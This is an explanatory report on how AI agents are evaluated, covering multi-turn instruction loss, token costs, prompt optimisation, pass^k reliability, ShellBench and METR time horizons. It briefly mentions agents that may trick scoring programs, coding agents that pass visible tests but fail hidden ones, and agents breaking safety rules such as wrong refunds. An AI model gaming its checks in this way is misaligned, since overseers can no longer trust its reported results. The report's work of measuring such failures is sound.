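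Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the same models got the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 97.3% to 43.8% on the database queries. On four of the six tasks, the researchers also tried two ways of repeating the instructions:

| How the instructions arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
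| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The second row shows that splitting up the instructions did little harm in itself. The last row is more surprising, because GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second row even though it had received the same pieces by the final turn. Its context also contained its own earlier attempts, and Laban and colleagues found that models relied on these too heavily. They often proposed a full solution before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept building on them. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's old mistakes lead to new ones.

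Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Even with the randomness of GPT-4o's output set to the minimum, the gap was still about 30 points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

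Laban and colleagues think real conversations go even worse, because their simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied every detail. But a real user can object to a wrong assumption as soon as it appears, and the models in the simulation weren't told that more details were coming. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

Once all the details are known, an easy remedy is for the user to start a new conversation with one message that contains them all. A harness could do the same for an agent by collecting the requirements first and then opening a fresh context without the early drafts.

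### The cost of a long run

An agent's prompt grows as it works. Suppose the agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each of 50 steps and rereads everything on every call. The first call reads 2,000 tokens and the last reads 100,000. Together they read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × (50 × 51)/2 = 2,550,000 tokens.

The work added only 100,000 tokens, so the agent processed each one about 25 times on average. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total number of tokens processed.

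OpenAI calculates the charge for tokens as

(input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000.

In a 2026 price list, OpenAI charges $5.00 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30.00 per million output tokens for one of its models. Without caching, reading the 2.55 million tokens would cost $12.75.

Caching works because a language model's calculations for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If a new call starts with exactly the same text as the last one, the provider can reuse the stored results. In the example, each call then has just 2,000 new tokens. The 100,000 new tokens cost $0.50 and the 2.45 million cached ones about $1.23, for a total of $1.73. (Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache.)

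A small change near the beginning of the prompt can undo this saving. If the harness writes the current time in the first line, everything after that line counts as new on each call, and the cost goes back up to nearly $12.75. Putting the time at the end avoids this.

The harness can also shorten the context by having the model summarise it. Suppose a 2,000-token summary replaces the whole history after every ten steps, except at the end of the run. The table includes the cost of making these summaries but leaves out the agent's other output, which is the same in every row.

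| Method | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 2.55 million | $12.75 |
| Caching | 2.55 million | $1.73 |
| Summaries | 0.72 million | $3.82 |
| Caching and summaries | 0.72 million | $1.08 |

With caching in place, summaries save only 65 cents over 50 steps. They matter much more over 500 steps, where rereading everything would cost about $130 even with caching, and the context would reach a million tokens, the limit for several current models.

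The summaries that produce these savings also lose detail. For example, "The database tests still fail" is accurate but omits the error code that would have led the agent to the cause twenty steps later. The harness can limit the damage by saving the full output in a file and noting the file's location in the summary. This helps only if the agent opens the file, so the summary has to include enough detail for the agent to recognize when it needs the full output.

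### What OpenAI's researchers spend

Tokens have become much cheaper. At the GPT-4 prices that AutoGPT's users paid in 2023, 2.55 million input tokens would have cost $76.50. But spending has gone up because people run more agents for longer.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October median as $2,400 a day. That fourfold increase in about two months fits Emberson's estimate for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

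If the agent in the example writes 500 tokens at each step, its output costs another 75 cents, and a cached run comes to about $2.48. The median researcher's $2,400 a day would pay for nearly a thousand such runs. But OpenAI's agents do larger jobs than this one. They ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, often several at once.

The dollar figures use customer list prices, but OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual costs are probably different. Few other employers could offer staff so much computing. The figures also measure use rather than benefit. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But researchers also complained about the agents' poor judgement and about "AI slop", which takes time to sort through.

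### When the model changes

A prompt that works with one version of a model can stop working with the next. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems and the same request to reply with code alone. The share of replies that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which would cause errors in a product that ran the replies unedited. The drop therefore didn't mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

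Moving to a different model carries a similar risk. Sclar and colleagues found that the layouts that worked best for one model were often not the best for another, and Wei and colleagues found that the same worked examples helped some models more than others. Neither study followed one product through successive updates, so they give no estimate of how often a working prompt breaks. Developers can often keep using the same version of a model, but providers eventually retire old versions.

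Testing probably makes up most of the upkeep. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a drop to 85%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The developer needs about 680 runs of each version. At $2.48 per run, testing the new version costs almost $1,700. Running both versions on the same cases may reduce the number of runs needed. A drop to 50% would show up after a few dozen runs. A single short prompt costs so little to run that the main expense is collecting test cases and checking the answers.

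### Letting software write the prompt

Once a developer has test cases and a way to score the results, software can search for a good prompt. An early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, gives a model some inputs with the right outputs and has it propose instructions that could have produced those outputs. It then tests the proposed instructions, keeps the best and has the model write variations on them.

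DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, does this for programs with several model calls. The programmer specifies each call's input and output, such as a customer's email and the department that should answer it. One of DSPy's optimisers runs the program on the training examples, keeps the runs that score well and puts them into the prompts as worked examples. Another, MIPRO, also has a model draft instructions, then tests combinations of instructions and examples. In the first tests, programs optimised with DSPy generally beat ordinary prompts with examples by more than 25% on GPT-3.5 and more than 65% on the smaller Llama 2 13B.

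Those methods learn mainly from scores. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, also has a model read what went wrong:

1. Divide the examples into a practice set and a comparison set, and score the starting prompt on the comparison set.
2. Choose a prompt from the collection of candidates. A prompt qualifies if no other does better on at least one comparison example, so one that handles an unusual case can survive a low average.
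3. Run it on a few practice examples and record the model's working, any tool results and comments from the checker.
4. Give this record to a model and ask for an improved prompt.
5. Test the new prompt on the same practice examples. If it does better than the old one, score it on the comparison set and add it to the collection.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

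Suppose the customer email reads "You charged me after I cancelled". The prompt sends it to billing, but the correct answer in the example is the cancellations team. After reading this failure, the model might add a rule that complaints about charges after a cancellation go to the cancellations team, which a score of zero alone would not have suggested.

On four tasks, GEPA scored about 10% higher on average than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also beat the second version of MIPRO by more than 10%. GEPA's developers made these comparisons using tasks that software could score. Step 5 has no reliable basis when the work has no clear score.

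Testing prompts on too few examples can make the best one look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, on 50 examples. If their errors are independent, the best will score around 90% by luck. In practice, the prompts will often fail on the same examples, which reduces the effect. The developer still needs fresh examples to find out how good the chosen prompt is. Otherwise, it may do worse on new examples, like the coding agents in AgentSWE, which scored well on the two cases they could see and badly on the hidden ones.

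The best prompts an optimiser finds can be odd. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, the best one for Llama 2 70B on a set of school mathematics problems presented the task as a *Star Trek* mission. A person would probably not have thought of that, and there is little reason to expect it to work with the next model. But the developer can rerun the optimiser after a model update, as long as the examples and the scoring method are still valid.

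### From prompts to context

Besides automatic search, changes in the job market and in the models themselves support the case that prompt engineering is disappearing. Companies hired prompt engineers during the boom after ChatGPT's release, but the job title has since become less common. Better models also seem to depend less on wording. When Laban and colleagues turned complete instructions into a list, three small models lost 8–14% of their scores, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. Although the larger Llama 4 Scout lost 9%, the results suggest that the extreme sensitivity Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 was partly a weakness of models at the time.

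Others say the work has moved to context engineering, which means deciding what the model reads on each call. This includes the user's request, standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and summaries of earlier steps. If an agent has 40 tools and each description takes 300 tokens, the descriptions add 12,000 tokens to every call, or 600,000 over 50 calls, even if the agent uses only three tools. Removing the other 37 saves money and leaves less irrelevant text in the context. But removing them halfway through the run changes the start of the prompt, so the provider has to process the rest again at the full rate.

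The results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view, since keeping more of GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning raised its score by 37 points. No study of polite wording or expert roles has found an average gain close to that size. But the gain came from a general setting that any developer can switch on, so no specialist had to design a harness for each game. Context engineering may lose some of its value, as step-by-step prompts did, once models and standard harnesses manage context by default.

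Finding out what the user wants and writing it down looks like the most durable part of prompt engineering. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* had trouble with wording, but they also had no set of test conversations to show whether their bot had improved. An optimiser can now handle the wording if somebody supplies examples and a way to score the results. A better model may fill in more of the missing requirements correctly, but if a particular company sends complaints about late charges to its cancellations team, someone still has to tell the model so or give it access to past emails.

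## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

An agent may send a customer's complaint to the cancellations team in the morning and an identical one to billing in the afternoon. One reason is that the model picks each token partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different search or plan. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation partly to rounding. A busy server may group the same calculations differently each time, and the tiny differences in the results can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

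### Eight successes in a row

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency and a benchmark that simulates customer service. One language model plays the customer, and the agent must use the company's tools and follow its written rules to help. Software then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. (With pass@k, one success is enough.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then for a single task

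pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 90% chance per attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Researchers estimate it from c successes in n attempts in the same way as pass@k, except that they count only the groups in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If four of five attempts succeeded, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, according to *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026). Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

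The average alone can't reveal such a pattern. An agent may have the same chance on every task, or it may always solve certain tasks and never solve the others. These two extremes set the limits for pass^8:

| Average success rate | pass^8 if every task has the same chance | pass^8 if the same tasks always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

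### Tasks that always, sometimes or never succeed

Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, never succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. Its pass^8 is about 33%, because it almost never succeeds on all eight attempts at an uncertain task. Its pass@8 is about 67%, because it almost always solves an uncertain task at least once in eight attempts.

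GPT-5 showed roughly this pattern in METR's tests on tasks of around two hours. But "always" is a loose description when each task was run only six times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six runs on about half of such tasks, yet would still fail one time in ten in regular use.

Retries help only with the third of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Even if a perfect checker identifies every failure, one retry raises the example agent's success rate from 50% to 58%, and unlimited retries raise it to at most 67%. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, one retry would raise the rate to 75%.

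The user doesn't know in advance which kind of task this is, but each result gives some evidence. After one failure, the chance that the agent can't do the task at all is two in three, and the next attempt succeeds only 17% of the time. After three failures, that drops to 6%, and it makes more sense to look for a missing fact, provide a better tool or switch models than to try again. After one success, the next attempt succeeds 83% of the time, which is well above the average of 50% but still too low for a task that nobody will check.

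### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, think that reliability involves more than repeated success. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems where failures can kill people, and derived twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing |
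| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted every task five times.

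Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and the amount of computing they used for the same task varied widely. They chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

However, the small gain in the overall score may make progress look slower than it was for users. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself an average of outcomes, steps and resources, so whether the agent repeats its outcome accounts for only a ninth of the total. An agent also loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route, which matters to an auditor but hardly to a passenger waiting for a refund. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because most models were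 already near the maximum. But Rabanser and colleagues also report outcome consistency separately, and the newest models did not reliably improve on that measure on both benchmarks either.

For each task, they calculate outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones by this measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another part of the explanation may be that a weak model scores well by failing at the same tasks every time.

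In the robustness tests, most agents did nearly as well as before when the researchers made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%. They also coped well with renamed fields and new date formats. Oddly, some did noticeably worse when the same instructions were worded differently, such as "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning". The newest models generally improved on this, but only modestly.

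The contrast, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive, fits the earlier finding that agents usually detect mistakes through error messages. A failed search returns an error, which prompts the agent to try again. If the agent misreads the day of a flight, the booking goes through without an error. The technical tests may also have been too easy, since they covered only some of the faults and changes that occur in real use.

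Recent models are more predictable in that their confidence is better calibrated. When they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. On GAIA, models' ability to give successes higher confidence than failures had not clearly improved, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

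The newest models broke far fewer safety rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high score.

They also discuss whether reliability needs to be measured separately, since a model that always succeeds is also consistent. Separate measurement adds little only when average success is close to 100%. At 99%, pass^8 must be at least 92%, but at 62.5% it could be anything from 2% to 62.5%, and only repeated runs can show the actual figure.

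The study's online summary, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, gives the same conclusions. None of the 15 models is from the GPT-6 generation. Newer evidence on that generation comes from a benchmark of everyday chores.

### What happens on longer tasks

Both Princeton benchmarks consist mostly of short tasks. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in three fields, split equally among four ranges of estimated human completion time. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 23,392 runs. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses.

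With the standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The best models lost less. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% to 82.8%, while Qwen3 30B fell from 75.8% to 34.3%. Short-task scores were a poor guide to these losses, since GLM-4.5 Air had the highest, 94.9%, and fell to 66.7%. Despite the paper's title, these main results are averages over single attempts, so they show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not how often an agent that succeeds at a task would fail if it tried again.

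The kind of work mattered as much as its length. The researchers also gave partial credit for finished parts of a task, with 1 as the maximum:

| Kind of task | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Document tasks got hardly any harder for agents as they got longer, because people spend much of the time on them reading. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

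Khanal and colleagues conclude that success declines faster than a constant error rate would predict, but in their own figures it declines more slowly for eight of the ten models. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks, should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones. It completed 22.2%. DeepSeek V3, however, should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5% but still completed 84.8%. The slower decline is more striking because the longer tasks take people far more than four times as long as the short ones. It agrees better with Hamilton's finding of a falling failure rate, though here too a mixture of easy and hard tasks could be the cause.

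The best models' results varied more between long tasks than between short ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. Khanal and colleagues interpret high variation as a sign of ability, but the average success rates alone nearly reproduce this pattern. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell towards 50%, from 94% on the two shorter ranges to 83% on the two longer ones, which increased the variance, while the small Llama 3.1 8B's fell further below 50%, from 18% to 5%, which reduced it.

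In the second harness, agents could save notes, which then appeared in the prompt on every call. No model did better with this harness on the longer tasks, and six did worse. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Notes gave good results in unfamiliar games and invented worlds, but there they often replaced a long record of old attempts. In this harness, the notes were added to the record of earlier attempts, and agents needed extra steps to write them.

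The study has limits that matter for current agents. The researchers mostly estimated the time ranges for people instead of timing them on the tasks, and checked only a sample themselves. The Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The harness also ended any run that had used 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may be due to this limit and not the model.

### A hundred everyday chores

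The most recent large test of repeated attempts is ShellBench, from the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first results in November, from 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%. In December, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 19 models and 84,600 runs, and Astra still had the highest average.

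The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task includes a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, with emails, receipts, calendars and some outdated or misleading records. On 90 of the 100 tasks, a language model grades the result against a list of criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them.

Astra succeeded at least once in 75.1% of the groups of three attempts. It succeeded all three times in 48.8%, once or twice in 26.3%, and never in 24.9%. If it had had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all three times in only 24% of groups. So the split between tasks that an agent always, sometimes and never completes also appears in a much newer model and in a different kind of work.

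Dividing the rate for three successes by the rate for single attempts gives the chance that an agent that succeeds once also succeeds on the other two attempts:

| Model | Single attempts that passed | All three attempts passed | Other two pass, given one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
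| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Tencent's Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| All models and harnesses | 42.9% | 26.5% | 62% |

By this measure, the best models are much more consistent than the weak ones. The Princeton result on small models is compatible with this, because Rabanser and colleagues also counted repeated failure as consistency. The last column shows more directly whether an agent that has done a chore correctly will do so again.

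The strict grading makes the agents look less useful than they may be. In one task, the user wants a place for dinner and asks which files determined the budget and timing. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it has a private event that evening. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, yet only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agents didn't name all the required files, an omission that would still have left most people with a good dinner. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that omissions accounted for 51% of failures in the November results.

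The grader is another source of variation. Koc and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the grader, although it also took the test and had the third-highest average. When people checked 278 of its decisions on single criteria, they agreed with 89.9%. They upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so it rejected some good work. It also graded each run only once, so an agent that produced the same note three times could get different verdicts. Koc acknowledges that this may explain some of the inconsistency.

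### How much the harness matters

Koc and colleagues compared the same models in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. Within one harness, the gap between the best and worst model was typically 47.9 percentage points. For one model, the gap between its best and worst harness was typically 8.3. Averaged over the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the scores lay between 42.2% and 44.7%, so no harness was clearly the best. (The OpenClaw Foundation's own harness came third.)

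Among the five best models, the choice of harness mattered slightly more than the choice of model. Scores typically differed by 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 points between models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes but 53.2% in Claude Code. The comparison understates the effect of the model a little, because picking the five highest scorers guarantees that their scores are close together. Still, someone choosing between these models would learn little from a test in a harness they don't plan to use.

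Some large gaps between harnesses may be due more to technical compatibility than to the agent's judgement. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its runs failed every criterion. Koc and colleagues treat such runs as a sign that the agent left no finished work, but they can't tell whether the model, the harness or the servers caused this. Changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and software together, so the test doesn't show which made the difference.

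### Correct answers that break a safety rule

In the December results, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion, up from the 15.7% Faisal reported for November. The original 12 models still average 15.7%, and the rise comes from seven new models, several of which have high failure rates. Astra failed in 9.4% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash in 26.0%.

Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed a safety criterion. In a task about freight charges, 40.2% of attempts recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a payment that included charges from the wrong month. In another task, 76.4% of attempts did not properly arrange for a child to be picked up from school.

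In these failures, the agents did not meet a written criterion, but no one actually paid an invoice or left a child waiting. An agent could fail the school criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. The grader was also least reliable on safety failures, with people upholding only 10 of the 17 they checked. That sample is too small to correct the overall rate, but it suggests the true rate could be quite a bit lower.

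### People are inconsistent too

An employee may also forget to name a source or miss a pickup in a crowded calendar, so comparing agents with a worker who never makes mistakes would be unfair. The studies of repeated attempts provide little basis for a better comparison. Koc and colleagues had people review the tasks and check the grader, but they report no human attempts at them. Khanal and colleagues used human completion times only to sort their tasks by length. Rabanser and colleagues compare models with one another and take their standards from industries that rely on much more than one person's consistency.

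For a human baseline, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They often fail on the longer tasks, but METR doesn't report whether the same person would get the same result on a second attempt at a task, so its data contain no human pass^k to compare with GPT-5's.

An agent and a person who are equally consistent might still not be equally safe to leave unsupervised. A person who is unsure about an invoice can ask a colleague, and after one bad mistake will probably be more careful next time. An agent usually starts each run with no memory of the last one, and a company may run thousands of copies with the same weakness. But running an agent again is cheap, while few managers would give three employees the same task.

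Rabanser and colleagues therefore want the required reliability to depend on who acts on the result. A programmer who reads each suggestion can work with an agent that is right 90% of the time, but the same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself. Variation is even useful for brainstorming, because repeated runs can produce different ideas.

Human consistency is hard to measure by repeating a task, because people remember what they did the first time. Researchers could instead give people and agents several versions of the same chore, with different names, dates and amounts, and count how many people and how many agents get every version right.

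## Do test results carry over to real work?

Managers considering giving work to agents usually have to rely on test results. The best known are METR's time horizons, which have been growing exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting METR's chart of them, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks its own researchers give to agents, and they were much lower than the chart might lead readers to expect.

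### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Skilled professionals typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, so a slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable measurement, for example because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks.

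The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look at suspicious runs in which it may have tricked the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds by e^β, so success declines faster when β is higher. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1.

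GPT-5 has a time horizon of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that its odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.76 each time task length doubles. Its success rate would then be 36% on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 24% on tasks four times as long. The half-life model would predict 25% and 6%.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can keep working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people METR times have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might need much less time.

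### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the tests included few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. The model's 80% horizon was far shorter. METR's first estimates, which it later corrected, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

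The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. That seemed much too low by March, but it was fairly close to the November figure, as far as results from different sets of tasks can be compared.

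Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. On tasks that call for judgement, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and had trouble designing evaluations. Such work is hard to mark, and Newsroom America adds that success can take a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If experts disagree about whether an evaluation is good, they will also disagree about how much models have improved at designing one.

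### What the statistical checks found

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes a human always makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from METR's data on 26 models without this assumption. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on the chart.

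The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, so it changes the early part of the chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated the models' abilities without converting them to human time, and when they rescaled those estimates to fit the same axis, the points nearly matched METR's.

They also warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. Their data end in May 2026, so they can't confirm the 27-hour figure. In other kinds of work, the relationship may already be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Similarly, Khanal and colleagues' document tasks got hardly any harder for agents as the tasks got longer. A time horizon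 has little meaning if long tasks aren't harder than short ones.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the times people took to complete tasks as exact and ignores failed attempts. A person who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, so leaving out such attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

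The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all these variations, because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, those people would have finished the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones would have. METR would then have underestimated the length of the longest tasks, and the true growth would be even faster than the chart shows. So the pace of improvement on METR's tasks looks fairly reliable, but the "27 hours" figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

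### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

On 18 November, OpenAI reported how often agents finish the work its researchers give them. Agents completed 46% of the tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

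Completing a task without intervention is a different standard from passing METR's automatic scoring. It can be too strict, because an agent that needs one hint fails it even if the agent saved the researcher an afternoon of work. It can also be too generous, because a researcher may accept a result and find the mistake a week later.

The increase since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If checks make up 20% of the delegated work, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers notice that agents are good at checks and raise the share of checks to 40%, the overall rate rises to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved.

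That would be about half of the reported increase. It probably can't explain the whole increase, because even a workload of nothing but inference coding would give a rate of 25% at today's level, above March's 23%. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents improve. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks from March.

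### How large is the gap?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) concluded from such figures that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam also used data on work inside Google from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and compared the 80% horizons in both companies with those that benchmarks and forecasts imply. METR has not measured every new model, so the benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The table shows how many times longer these extrapolated horizons are than the horizons on real work.

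| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI extrapolation for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast from 2025 | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI extrapolation for the best models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

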